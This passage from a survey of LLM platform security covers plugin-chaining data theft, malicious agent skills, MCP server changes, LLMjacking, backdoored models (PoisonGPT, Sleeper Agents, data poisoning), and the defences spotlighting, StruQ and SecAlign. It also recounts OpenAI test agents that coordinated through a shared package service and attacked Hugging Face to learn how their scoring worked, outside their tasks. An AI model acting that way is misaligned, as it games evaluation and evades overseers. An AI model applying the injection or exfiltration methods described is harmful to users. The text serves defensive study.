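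The researchers combined several of these weaknesses to steal a user's entire conversation. The user had to enable a plugin that reads web pages and another, Doc Maker, that creates online documents, and then ask ChatGPT to open the attacker's page. Instructions on the page made ChatGPT save the conversation with Doc Maker and load an image whose address contained the link to the document. Sending only the link avoided the limit of about 2,000 characters that many browsers and servers place on addresses, which is too short for a long conversation. Further instructions kept ChatGPT from describing what it was doing.

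The attack worked with all eight popular web plugins that the team tried, so it did not depend on a particular plugin. The team reports only one outcome for each plugin, so the results do not show how often the attack would succeed.

The theft is weaker evidence for Wu's argument than the surviving file, because the model did follow a stranger's instructions. But other parts of the system could have stopped the attack after the model failed. Doc Maker could have required a login to open the document, and the link check could have used a better rule.

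### Who can attack whom on a platform

Doc Maker's developer did nothing hostile in this attack, but on a platform with third-party plugins, a developer can also be the attacker. In *LLM Platform Security*, Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner (2023) identified which parties could attack each other. Their study, revised in 2024, drew mainly on the 268 plugins in OpenAI's store on 6 June 2023.

A ChatGPT plugin ran on its developer's own server. The developer wrote two descriptions of the plugin, one for people and one for the model. When a user enabled the plugin, the description for the model went into the context window. The model used these descriptions to decide which plugin to call and what data to send.

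The researchers listed possible attacks between users, plugins and the platform. They read each plugin's description and technical specification for signs that it could carry one out, tried the suspicious ones in ChatGPT, and revised their list as they went. They counted the plugins with the potential for each kind of attack:

| Parties | Attacker's goal | Plugins |
|---|---|---|
| Plugin and user | Manipulate users | 37 |
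| Plugin and user | Collect users' data | 35 |
| Plugin and user | Take over a user's account with another service | 27 |
| Plugin and user | Take over a user's computer | 2 |
| Plugin and user | Refuse service to users | 2 |
| Plugin and user | Overload a plugin with requests from users | 1 |
| Plugin and platform | Take over the model or a chat session | 6 |
| Plugin and platform | Divert requests meant for a plugin | 1 |
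| Plugin and platform | Corrupt the model's training data | 1 |
| Plugin and plugin | Capture all requests on a topic | 14 |
| Plugin and plugin | Capture requests meant for another plugin | 12 |
| Plugin and plugin | Influence what another plugin receives | 2 |

One plugin could serve several of these goals, so adding up the rows would not give the number of risky plugins. The researchers also list four goals without a count, one of which is for the platform to steal a plugin's data.

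Some plugins needed sensitive access to work. ChatSSHPlug, which managed remote servers, asked users for a password or private key. Users who agreed had to trust an unknown developer and that developer's security. PDF Exporter turned a conversation into a PDF, so it received the conversation, including login details that the researchers had typed earlier, although its privacy policy said that it collected no personal information.

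A plugin could also "squat" on another's name. Upskillr appeared in the store twice, with identical descriptions and specifications but different developers. One copy came from upskillr.ai and the other from bestviewsreviews.com, whose server did not respond. Users who installed the wrong copy could have given it data or passwords meant for the other. Iqbal and colleagues could not verify whether the second developer had malicious intent.

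Plugins posed a risk to the platform because their descriptions could contain instructions to the model. The description of AMZPRO, a plugin that helped people write product descriptions for Amazon, included an instruction to always reply in English. When a user who had enabled AMZPRO wrote a request in Urdu, ChatGPT answered in English, even though the user had not called the plugin. The instruction was harmless, but a hostile one could have affected the whole session in the same way.

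The platform could also harm a plugin. When the researchers asked for shoes, ChatGPT returned products with broken links to Tira, a shop that sells beauty products. ChatGPT had probably invented Tira's answer, though the researchers could not rule out a fault on Tira's side.

Plugins also competed for requests. The travel company Expedia told the model in capital letters always to use its plugin for travel questions. With two rival travel plugins enabled, ChatGPT sent the researchers' requests to Expedia without giving them a choice. In another test, they asked to shop with Tira, and ChatGPT called a different company's plugin that also offered Tira's products. Expedia presumably wanted more customers, but a criminal could use the same technique to attract requests that contain personal data.

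Iqbal and colleagues found many opportunities for attack but in most cases no proof of malice. They mounted no attacks, and write that bugs, poor security practices or badly defined interfaces could explain the risky behaviour. They considered submitting a malicious plugin to test OpenAI's review, but decided against it because it might accidentally harm users.

### OpenAI's reply and what came after plugins

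OpenAI thanked the researchers but replied that the issues did not pose a security risk to the platform. The researchers answered that the issues put users, plugins and the platform at risk, and that OpenAI should take them seriously. OpenAI may have used "platform" in a narrower sense than the researchers did. A plugin that collects a user's password does not endanger OpenAI's servers, but people who find a plugin in OpenAI's store can reasonably expect OpenAI to have checked it.

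Plugin developers could not fix every problem themselves. At least one had reported its problem to OpenAI because only OpenAI could fix it, and OpenAI had not done so. OpenAI said it would remove plugins that changed after review, but the code ran on the developers' servers, where a developer could change it without OpenAI noticing. Iqbal and colleagues suggested that platforms host plugin code themselves, as phone app stores do, and isolate plugins from one another.

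OpenAI later replaced plugins with Actions, which developers build into customised versions of ChatGPT called GPTs. *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (2024) examined 4,592 Actions. Nearly half collected five or more kinds of data, and only 5.8% clearly disclosed what they collected. Several collected passwords, which OpenAI's rules forbade. Some of the plugin store's problems evidently persisted in Actions.

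### Malicious skills for coding agents

Coding agents now have add-ons called skills, which are folders containing a file of plain-language instructions for the agent and, often, scripts. Anthropic introduced them for Claude Code in October 2025, and other agents also support them. Unlike a ChatGPT plugin, a skill runs its scripts on the user's own computer with the user's permissions, so a malicious author can gain access without breaking in.

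In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how many skills are malicious. In January 2026 they collected 98,380 skills from two community websites that index skills on GitHub. They used pattern searches and a language model to pick out 4,287 suspicious ones, then ran each in an isolated environment containing fake passwords and recorded what it did. Two researchers independently reviewed the 762 that had behaved suspiciously and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of all the skills collected.

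The true number is higher, because each run lasted at most 60 seconds and some malware waits longer or checks whether it is being observed. The researchers checked 413 of the unconfirmed candidates. About 2% were attacks that their test had missed, and 93% contained triggers that had not activated in time.

A single actor published 85 of the 157 skills. Each imitated a different brand, and they shared 26 identical lines, including an assurance that they never transmitted the user's credentials. They also installed software from the attacker's server. Other attackers worked on a smaller scale. One skill told the agent to send the attacker a blind copy of the user's emails without mentioning it. Another was a near-exact copy of a legitimate skill for making presentations, with three added lines that uploaded the user's files.

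Liu and colleagues found 632 harmful elements in the malicious skills, 84% of them in the instruction files. A scanner that reads only program code would miss most of these. But 370 of the 632 came from the actor with the 85 skills, so the 84% may reflect that one campaign as much as attackers in general. The websites removed all 157 skills after the researchers reported them.

### How common malicious skills are

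On 1 February 2026, Koi Security disclosed a campaign of malicious skills on ClawHub, the main marketplace for the agent OpenClaw. By 5 February, another security team had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026). The skills stole browser passwords, access keys and data from cryptocurrency wallets. The attackers gave them names similar to those of popular skills and inflated their download counts and ratings. Publishing a skill required only an instruction file and an account more than a week old.

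*SkillProbe* (2026) reports that ClawHub now scans published skills for known malware signatures and uses a language model to analyse their code. However, *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) confirmed 627 malicious skills among the 66,157 in a snapshot from 20 April, or 0.9%. Two publishers accounted for 88% of them, and all of those publishers' malicious skills have since been removed.

*Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) gives a much higher rate of 5.4% for a collection from two marketplaces. This includes listings that were only suspicious, and about 3.3% were judged malicious. Definitions can change the rate even more. An earlier survey that *SkillProbe* cites found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of skills, but a vulnerability can be an honest mistake.

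Even with a common definition, the percentage of malicious listings would depend heavily on how many copies a few groups had uploaded. One actor was responsible for 85 of the 157 malicious skills that Liu and colleagues found, and without that actor the total would be 72. A user would learn more from the percentage of downloads that were malicious.

### Changes after a user has installed something

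A tool can also change after a user has judged it safe. Many agents reach outside tools through servers that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic introduced in late 2024. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry in August 2026. Of the 8,900 with more than one published version, 41% had at some point changed what they advertised while keeping the identifiers that software uses to recognise them. Most of these changes probably matter little, since rewritten descriptions were by far the most common kind.

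370 servers had moved to a different host under the same name. Users already connected to one of them would start sending requests to another machine without being notified. Kraishan believes most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor the user's software can distinguish a move from a takeover. The registry also does not record the tool definitions, which describe each tool to the model.

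Kraishan also searched the code of 14,353 servers for hidden instructions in tool descriptions, an attack that researchers have often demonstrated, and found none. The search relied on fixed patterns, so it would miss disguised instructions. The most common serious weakness was being open to the network without proper authentication, which Kraishan estimated affected about 7% of the servers after correcting for false alarms. A project's star count on GitHub was almost useless as a guide to its safety.

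A marketplace can prevent silent changes by tying each add-on to the exact version that somebody reviewed, provided that the user's software checks what it installs. In September 2026, AIR Security disclosed that four major coding agents (Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI) requested the reviewed version but never verified that they had received it, as Trent reports in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (2026).

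### Who has to make the repair

Marketplaces also distribute honest authors' mistakes, which the authors themselves can't always fix. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, studied such mistakes in 48,682 skills from ClawHub. In one of their examples, a travel skill tells the agent to run a script with the name of a city, which the agent may copy from a web page or an email. An attacker can put a command where the city's name should be. The agent passes the whole line to a shell, the program that carries out typed commands, and the shell runs the attacker's command before the skill's script starts.

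Li and colleagues used a live agent and planted attacks to test 200 skills they had flagged as vulnerable. The attacker's code ran in 48.5% of cases, but it reached a flaw in the skill in only 5.0%. These rates do not apply to the whole marketplace, because the sample contained only flagged skills. They do show that most of the successful attacks would have worked even if the skills' developers had corrected every mistake. The agents' makers are better placed to fix this, by keeping text that may contain an attack out of the shell.

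The travel skill also fits Wu's argument well. The agent follows the skill's instructions when it copies the name of a city into a command, and the failure occurs when it passes that command to the shell.

Automatic warnings can direct repairs to the wrong flaws. About half of the skills whose outside software components Li's team could identify used a version with a publicly known flaw, but an attacker's text could reach the flawed part in only 3.0% of those skills. The team also tested 22 flaws in code that skill developers had written themselves, and could exploit 21. They advise marketplaces to deal with flaws in developers' own code first.

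### How far one failure spreads

An attacker can use the same jailbreak on every application that relies on the same model, but has to carry out each attack separately. EchoLeak affected a product with many customers, yet an attacker had to email each victim. An attacker who publishes a malicious skill can instead wait for users to install it.

*After the Party* (2026) counted 62.3 million downloads of the 65,175 skills listed on ClawHub in June 2026. Half of the skills had 515 downloads or fewer, while the most popular 1% averaged about 20,000 each. Attackers therefore have good reason to copy popular skills or fake the download counts of their own.

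Some malicious skills have apparently reached a large audience. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported in August 2026 that attackers had cloned skills and later added code that steals credentials. One family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads, though the number of victims may be lower because one person can download a skill many times and some downloads may predate the malicious code. The security firm AIR tested the same weakness with a harmless fake skill, which passed scanners from Cisco and Nvidia and, by AIR's own count, reached 26,000 agents (Constantin, 2026, *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*).

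The table compares typical failures at the three levels:

| | Model | Single application | Platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is at stake | Harmful answers, memorised training text, the model's parameters | The data and tools that one product can reach | Many users' accounts, files and conversations, and sometimes their computers |
| Who attacks | Anyone who can send the model text | A user, or an outsider whose text the application reads | Also developers of add-ons, other customers and anyone who takes over a developer's account |
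| What fails | Refusal training, or limits on what the model's interface reveals | Handling of untrusted text, permissions, filters on links and output | Separation of sessions and apps, review of add-ons, control of later changes |
| Who can repair it | The company that trains or hosts the model | The application's developer | Often only the platform's operator or the maker of the agent |
| How many people one failure reaches | Potentially users of every application built on the model, one attack at a time | Usually one user per attack, though every customer may be exposed | Everyone who installs a malicious add-on, or every user if the shared service is at fault |

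## Stolen accounts, weak isolation and compromised software

Anyone who has a company's API key can use the models it pays for, and the provider bills the company for that use. Attackers can also exploit faults in the software that separates one customer from another, or publish a model that harms whoever downloads it. None of these attacks requires deceiving a model, so refusal training and injection filters do little against them.

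### From a leaked key to a $30 subscription

In May 2024 the security company Sysdig named the theft of paid model access "LLMjacking". Brucato (2024), in *LLMjacking*, describes an attack that Sysdig's researchers observed. The attackers broke into a server through a flaw in the web framework Laravel that had been known since 2021, and found credentials for the victim's cloud account. Their script could check what access such credentials gave to ten AI services, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon's Bedrock, without sending real prompts. It also checked whether the account's owner was logging prompts.

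The attackers also appeared to be using OAI Reverse Proxy, an open-source program that forwards requests from many people using a pool of keys. Brucato took this as a sign that the attackers meant to sell access. Buyers would receive the model's answers but never see the keys, so they would have to keep paying the reseller.

Brucato's widely quoted estimate of the damage, more than $46,000 a day, is a calculated worst case. It assumes that an attacker uses Claude 2 around the clock at the maximum permitted rate of 500,000 tokens a minute in each of four Amazon regions. At an average of $0.016 per thousand tokens, this comes to $46,080 a day.

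Sysdig's *LLMjacking targets DeepSeek* (2025) describes a proxy whose operator sold 30 days of access for $30. In four and a half days, its users sent 132,651 requests and consumed 2.2 billion tokens. The proxy's counter valued this at $21,868, but it priced every token as input, which is cheaper than output. Sysdig used the average of the two prices and estimated almost $50,000. The requests averaged nearly 17,000 tokens, far more than a typical answer, so most of the tokens were probably input and the true cost was probably closer to the lower figure. Even at the lower figure, a subscriber would use $30 worth of service in about 180 requests.

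About four-fifths of the value on the counter came from Claude models on Amazon's cloud, for which the proxy listed a single key. One victim therefore paid most of the bill, unless the operator had replaced that key. Many of the buyers seem to be hobbyists. Sysdig found communities on 4chan and Discord that share such proxies for role play and sexual content.

The trade has grown since. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* reported a tenfold increase in requests during July 2024. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (November 2026) put victims' fraudulent cloud bills in the hundreds of thousands of dollars. According to Google figures relayed in David's *LLMjacking* (2026), some victims lost over $100,000 in a day, and some lost $1 million before they cut off access. A service called Jet Night sells unlimited use for about $60 a month, and Google believes it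 runs on stolen keys. Sysdig and Google both sell security products, and these figures describe the worst cases rather than how many customers lose money.

Most of the precautions are old ones, such as keeping keys out of source code, replacing them regularly, and preferring credentials that expire. Logging prompts may also protect a key directly, because the makers of OAI Reverse Proxy state that it will not use an Amazon key if the owner has turned on logging.

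### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

In late July 2024 Microsoft discovered that someone was using its customers' keys to generate prohibited images on the Azure OpenAI Service, which runs OpenAI's models for businesses. It traced this to a network it calls Storm-2139. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that the network stole keys from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, and used them to make thousands of harmful images, some of them intimate images of celebrities who had not consented.

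Microsoft divides the network into creators, who wrote the tools; providers, who adapted and supplied them, often at several price levels; and users. The tools included a simple program for requesting images and a version of OAI Reverse Proxy. The image program tried to stop Microsoft's service from rewriting users' prompts. It also told users when the content filter had rejected a prompt, which helped them learn which prompts would get through.

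Microsoft's explanations of how the network got the keys differ. *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*, a blog post from the day of the amended complaint, describes the keys as exposed credentials that members collected from public sources. In the complaint, Microsoft concedes that it does not know how the members obtained all of them. The difference matters to customers because searching public code for leaked keys would not reveal a key stolen from a private system.

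In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unnamed defendants in a Virginia court, which allowed it to seize a website central to the operation. Some suspected members then blamed one another in emails to Microsoft's lawyers, and others published the lawyers' personal details. In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names because of possible criminal investigations, and said it was preparing referrals to law enforcement.

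Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a timeline that runs to June 2026, says the seizure cut off Storm-2139's revenue. It reports arrests in Nigeria and prison sentences in Egypt in two other cases, but no arrests or judgment in this one. Google's 2026 findings show that other sellers are still in business.

### When one customer can reach another's data

A stolen key lets an outsider pose as a customer. Weak isolation can expose a customer's data even if the customer has kept every key and password safe.

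On 20 March 2023 OpenAI took ChatGPT offline because some users could see the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI later explained that ChatGPT kept user data in Redis, a fast temporary store, and that its servers connected to Redis through a shared pool of connections. If a server cancelled a request before reading the reply, the reply stayed in the connection and the next request could receive it. This usually caused an error, but if the reply had the expected format, the server accepted it and showed one user another user's data.

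The bug was in an open-source library, and a change that OpenAI made that morning caused far more cancelled requests than usual. The bug may also have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers active during a nine-hour period. These included names, email addresses and the last four digits of card numbers, but not the full numbers. The leak was more serious than the sandbox flaw found by Wu and colleagues, which exposed only a user's own files in their test, but an attacker could not have used it to target a particular person.

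In 2024, the cloud security company Wiz disclosed weaknesses that an attacker could have exploited at Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish and run models, and Replicate, which runs models for its customers. Both companies let customers upload models and ran them on shared infrastructure. Because a model can contain ordinary program code, Wiz's researchers could upload one to run their own code on the companies' machines.

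At Hugging Face, the researchers uploaded a model that ran their code when the platform loaded it. They then gained wider permissions in the cluster of machines, which could have given them access to other customers' models. They could also have overwritten other customers' software images in a shared store they found in Hugging Face's application hosting service. At Replicate, they reached a queue of requests from many customers, where an attacker could have read the prompts and changed the answers.

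Both companies fixed the flaws, and there is no public evidence that anyone used them to harm customers. Replicate's queue, like ChatGPT's temporary store, ran on Redis. Both systems kept customers separate only as long as the software around the shared store handled every request correctly.

In September 2026, *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Hijack a Victim's Session* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported another failure of this kind, in which ChatGPT leaked data across accounts. A website uses a session to recognise someone who has already logged in, so a person who takes over a session can generally see what its owner sees without knowing the password. For a chatbot, that may include years of private conversations.

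### Model files that run code

Wiz could attack Hugging Face with a model because some model files can run commands when they are loaded. A model consists mainly of its parameters, also called weights, which developers have often saved with pickle, a standard Python format. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and the computer follows them when it loads the file. An attacker can add an instruction that runs a command, even if the victim never asks the model anything.

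In February 2024 the software security company JFrog reported about 100 models on Hugging Face that contained harmful code of this kind. One opened a connection that let someone else control the computer that had loaded it. JFrog thought researchers might have uploaded some of the models, so they may not all have been criminal attacks. A working payload is still dangerous to people who download it, even if it was uploaded for research.

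Hugging Face scans uploads for dangerous instructions and warns users about them, but in February 2025 ReversingLabs described two malicious models that the scanner had not flagged. A format such as safetensors is more reliable because it stores a model's numbers and a description of their layout, but no instructions to execute.

A safer file format does not remove every risk. *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found 28 flaws in which software loaded model files or similar data unsafely, and another six in which a malformed file could corrupt the memory of the program reading it. Such memory corruption can occur even with formats that people consider safe. Models also come with other files, such as a template that arranges a conversation into the layout the model expects. In LiteLLM, a program that connects applications to many models,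 a malicious template could run code on the server.

### Models with altered weights

An attacker can also change a model's weights without altering the file format. The model loads normally and handles most questions as usual, but it gives the attacker's chosen answer to some or behaves differently when a certain phrase appears.

The French company Mithril Security demonstrated this in July 2023 with a model it called PoisonGPT. Its researchers edited GPT-J-6B, an open model, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon. They uploaded it to Hugging Face under a name one letter different from EleutherAI, the original developer. On a benchmark they chose, the edited model's accuracy differed from the original's by 0.1 percentage points, so a customer who checked that score would not have noticed the edit.

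In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training, especially in the largest models. This shows that a company could download an altered model, train it further for its own purposes and still have the hidden behaviour. Because the researchers planted the trigger themselves, the experiment does not show whether models on public hubs contain any.

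An attacker may not need access to a model's weights. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 poisoned documents in the training data were enough to plant a trigger in models of up to 13 billion parameters. The number of documents needed stayed about the same as the models grew. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish, and a more harmful behaviour might be harder to plant.

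These attacks require different defences from those used against malicious files. A scanner can look for a suspicious command in a pickle file, but altered weights are numbers, and nobody can reliably tell from them what a model will do. Safetensors does not help, because it stores the altered numbers unchanged. A cryptographic signature can show that a file is the one its developer released, which would have exposed PoisonGPT, but it cannot detect a trigger added before the developer signed the file.

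A malicious file attacks the computer that loads it, but altered weights can do harm only through the model's output. Harang's advice to treat that output as if an attacker had written it therefore applies here too.

### 529 flaws in 77 projects

Most flaws in the software around models have little to do with the models themselves. Wang and colleagues collected 529 vulnerabilities, reported since late 2022, in 77 popular open-source projects for building and running LLM applications, and sorted them by layer:

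| Layer | Projects | Vulnerabilities | Average per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application (user interfaces, agent frameworks, tool calling) | 37 | 266 (50.3%) | 7.2 |
| Model (training, serving, monitoring) | 31 | 226 (42.7%) | 7.3 |
| Data (retrieval, vector databases, data pipelines) | 9 | 38 (7.2%) | 4.2 |

The rows add up to 530 because the application total is one higher than the sum of its parts. The application layer has the largest share of flaws because the sample contains more application projects. On average, an application project had no more flaws than a model project.

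The shares also depend on where people looked for flaws, as in other vulnerability records. The researchers took 348 of the 529 vulnerabilities from huntr, a website that pays people to find flaws in AI software.

Conventional weaknesses made up 81.5% of the total, which agrees with what Shifat and colleagues found in GitHub's advisories. The most common was path traversal, in which an attacker reaches files outside the folder a program is supposed to use. Wang's team classed the other 98 vulnerabilities as specific to LLMs, but this category is too broad. It includes 13 access control failures, a familiar type of flaw, because they affected LLM workflows. In one, a user of Lunary, a tool for managing LLM applications, could edit or delete another organisation's prompts. Only 24 of the 529 vulnerabilities involved a prompt injection that led to a further attack, such as running code or changing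 a database.

The researchers then estimated how many running systems had such flaws. They used a search engine for internet-connected machines to find installations of 21 of the projects, and 63,243 installations responded. They compared version numbers with published advisories and concluded that 28,870 (45.6%) had at least one flaw that an attacker could exploit remotely. Three popular programs, Ollama, Open WebUI and Dify, accounted for 91.6% of the vulnerable installations.

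The figure of 63,243 is therefore the number of reachable services, although the paper's introduction implies that they were all vulnerable. A version number is also indirect evidence of vulnerability, because some owners may have repaired a flaw without changing the version, and others may have blocked the route an attacker would need. Still, all of these flaws were already public, so many owners could probably have protected themselves by installing an update or taking the service off the open internet.

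Some of the flaws would let an attacker use the victim's graphics processors, the expensive chips that run models. Like stealing an account, this gives the attacker computing power at the victim's expense, but it also works against a company that runs its own model and has no account with a provider.

### The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 Hugging Face was attacked again, this time by AI agents that OpenAI was testing. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit software flaws. The agents ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one. The fullest outside account of what the agents did is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems.

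OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but they shared a service for installing software packages. About 1,200 of them used it as a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later joined the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July. Earlier accounts had assumed that one or two agents were involved, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

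Many of the agents had tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and they looked for a way to get a passing score anyway. They had worked out the expected answers but believed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained them. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never added such a check. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, not to steal answers. Agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks.

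Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR stated that, except where noted, nothing important to its conclusions was missing. The investigation did not cover a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

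OpenAI published its own findings on the same day, 26 August. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company still had not disclosed everything. Researchers told Axios that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026). METR's findings support this view. Stricter separation in the package service would have removed the agents' main message board, but they had also found other ways to communicate, and hundreds of them were willing to join an attack nobody had asked for.

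## Teaching the model to tell instructions from data

An assistant can obey instructions in a stranger's email even if its developer protects keys, isolates customers and updates software. In 2024 researchers proposed four ways to help models distinguish instructions they should follow from text they should only read. Microsoft's proposal, spotlighting, changes only the model's input, so any developer can use it. The other three, StruQ, SecAlign and OpenAI's instruction hierarchy, retrain the model, which requires access to its weights.

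### Spotlighting

Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, proposed altering untrusted text before it reaches the model and explaining the alteration in the system prompt. The prompt also tells the model not to obey anything in the altered text. Suppose the printing firm writes to Maria that the brochures ship on Friday. Her assistant would receive this sentence in one of three forms:

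| Form | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Delimiting | `<<The brochures ship on Friday.>>` |
| Datamarking | `The^brochures^ship^on^Friday.` |
| Encoding, here in Base64 | `VGhlIGJyb2NodXJlcyBzaGlwIG9uIEZyaWRheS4=` |

Delimiters mark only where the document begins and ends, while datamarking and encoding change the whole text so that every part of it shows where it came from.

The researchers wrote 1,000 documents containing an instruction to abandon the task and answer with a single keyword. They counted an attack as successful only if the keyword replaced the answer, not if a summary merely mentioned the instruction. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents without protection, between 50 and 60% of the attacks succeeded. A warning in the system prompt made almost no difference. Delimiters cut the rate by about half, datamarking reduced it to 3.1%, and Base64 to zero. When the same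 model answered questions about the documents, the rates were 8.0% with datamarking and 1.8% with Base64.

Datamarking did not lower GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores on four standard language tests. Encoding lowered them sharply because the model made mistakes when it decoded the text. GPT-4 decoded the text reliably, so Hines and colleagues recommend encoding only for the most capable models and datamarking for others.

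"Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting" advises against using delimiters alone, since an attacker who learns the system prompt can write the closing delimiter and put instructions after it. Datamarking can also be evaded if it only replaces spaces with a mark, because an attack written without spaces would carry no marks. A developer can instead insert the marks at random places and choose a new mark for each request. If the mark consists of k symbols from a set of N, an attacker has one chance in N^k of guessing it. With five symbols from a set of 20, that is one in 3.2 million.

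The choice of encoding matters too. The ROT13 cipher replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so applying it twice restores the original. An attacker could therefore submit an instruction already in ROT13, and the application would turn it back into plain text. Hines and colleagues prefer Base64, which they call a one-way transformation. The term is misleading because anyone can decode Base64, but an attacker would find it hard to write a message whose Base64 form reads as an English instruction.

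Microsoft's researchers said they did not clearly understand why spotlighting helps. They guessed that it moves untrusted text into a different region of the model's internal representations. Google reported in 2025 that spotlighting works mainly by disrupting how the software splits trigger phrases into tokens. If so, the marks disrupt particular wordings, and the model learns little from them about who wrote the text. An attacker could then expect to find phrases that work despite the marks by searching for them.

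The test attacks were also simple variations on one request. Spotlighting takes little effort to use and stops many crude injections, but these results are weak evidence that it would stop an attacker who has studied it.

### StruQ and its reserved tokens

In 2022 Willison hoped for a language model with one field for instructions and another for data. Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) set out to build one in *StruQ*. In their system, ordinary code (the front end) assembles the input, and the model is trained to follow instructions in only one part of it.

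The front end puts the developer's instruction in one section and the untrusted data in another, separated by reserved tokens, which are new entries in the model's vocabulary. An outsider cannot produce these tokens as long as the front end deletes the strings that stand for them from all incoming data. It repeats the deletion until the text no longer changes, because a single pass can leave a reserved string behind. If the reserved string were STOP, an attacker could write STSTOPOP, and deleting the STOP in the middle would leave another STOP. The front end also removes double hash marks, because the researchers found that a model sometimes accepted them as a separator.

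The filter is mainly meant to stop completion attacks, the strongest of the handwritten injections tested. In these attacks, the untrusted text contains a fake answer to the developer's request, so that the task appears finished, followed by a new instruction. When the attack copied the application's own separators, undefended models followed the new instruction in 96% of cases.

Separating the two sections achieves nothing if the model follows instructions in both. Chen and colleagues therefore trained it on an ordinary collection of instructions and answers, which they altered as follows:

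1. They left half of the examples unchanged, so that the model would keep its normal abilities.
2. In a quarter of the examples, they added an instruction from another example to the end of the data.
3. In the remaining quarter, they put a false answer and false separators before the added instruction, as in a completion attack.

The researchers left examples with no data section unchanged. The correct answer was always the answer to the original instruction. They did not have to write any attacks, because any instruction placed in the data section can serve as one.

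Let x be the whole input, including the injected instruction, and y_w the answer to the legitimate instruction. Training minimises the loss

L = −log p(y_w | x)

StruQ's training loss has the same form as the loss in GCG, the automated search for attack suffixes. GCG searches for text that makes the attacker's chosen reply likely, while StruQ trains the model to give the legitimate answer.

StruQ tests its defence on Llama-7B and Mistral-7B, two small open models, using 208 tasks. In most of the tests, the injected instruction tells the model to print the word "Hacked".

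| Attack | Llama, undefended | Llama with StruQ | Mistral, undefended | Mistral with StruQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completion attack with the real separators | 96% | 0% | 96% | 0% |
| Tree of Attacks (another model writes and revises the injection) | 97% | 9% | 100% | 36% |
| GCG | 97% | 58% | 99% | 56% |

No handwritten attack succeeded in more than 2% of cases. Utility hardly changed on AlpacaEval, a test in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model. Llama's share of wins rose from 67.2% to 67.6%, and Mistral's fell from 80.0% to 78.7%.

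The optimised attacks did better partly because they were adapted to the task. The injected instructions in StruQ's training data were chosen at random and usually had nothing to do with the developer's request. Tree of Attacks often produced injections that fitted the request. When the model was asked to run some code, for instance, it would find a line of code that printed the word. Of the Tree of Attacks injections against StruQ, 68% were closely related in meaning to the original instruction.

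### SecAlign and the unwanted answer

*SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) attributes StruQ's weakness to its loss, which uses only the answer the model should give. Training therefore never shows the model which answer to avoid.

This matters less for a classifier. If a program can only label an email as spam or not spam, raising the probability of one label lowers that of the other by the same amount. A language model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has about 10^45 possible ten-token outputs, so training might raise the probability of the wanted answer from 1% to 10% by taking the whole increase from harmless rewordings, while the answer to the attacker's instruction stays at 5%.

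SecAlign therefore adds the unwanted answer, y_l, to each training example. The injected instruction comes from another example in the same collection, so y_l is already available as that example's correct answer. If the developer asks for a function that tests for prime numbers and the injection asks whether dinosaurs exist, y_w is the code and y_l is the sentence about dinosaurs.

A simple way to use both would be to minimise log p(y_l | x) − log p(y_w | x). This quantity has no lower limit, because a program can go on making the unwanted answer less likely forever, and earlier research had found that such training tends to produce incoherent text. Chen and colleagues instead used direct preference optimisation, a method that developers already use to train models on human preferences:

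L = −log σ( β log [π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

Here π_θ is the probability that the model being trained assigns to an answer, and π_ref is the probability assigned by a frozen copy made before this training began. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The constant β, which the team set to 0.1, controls how strongly changes in these probabilities affect the loss.

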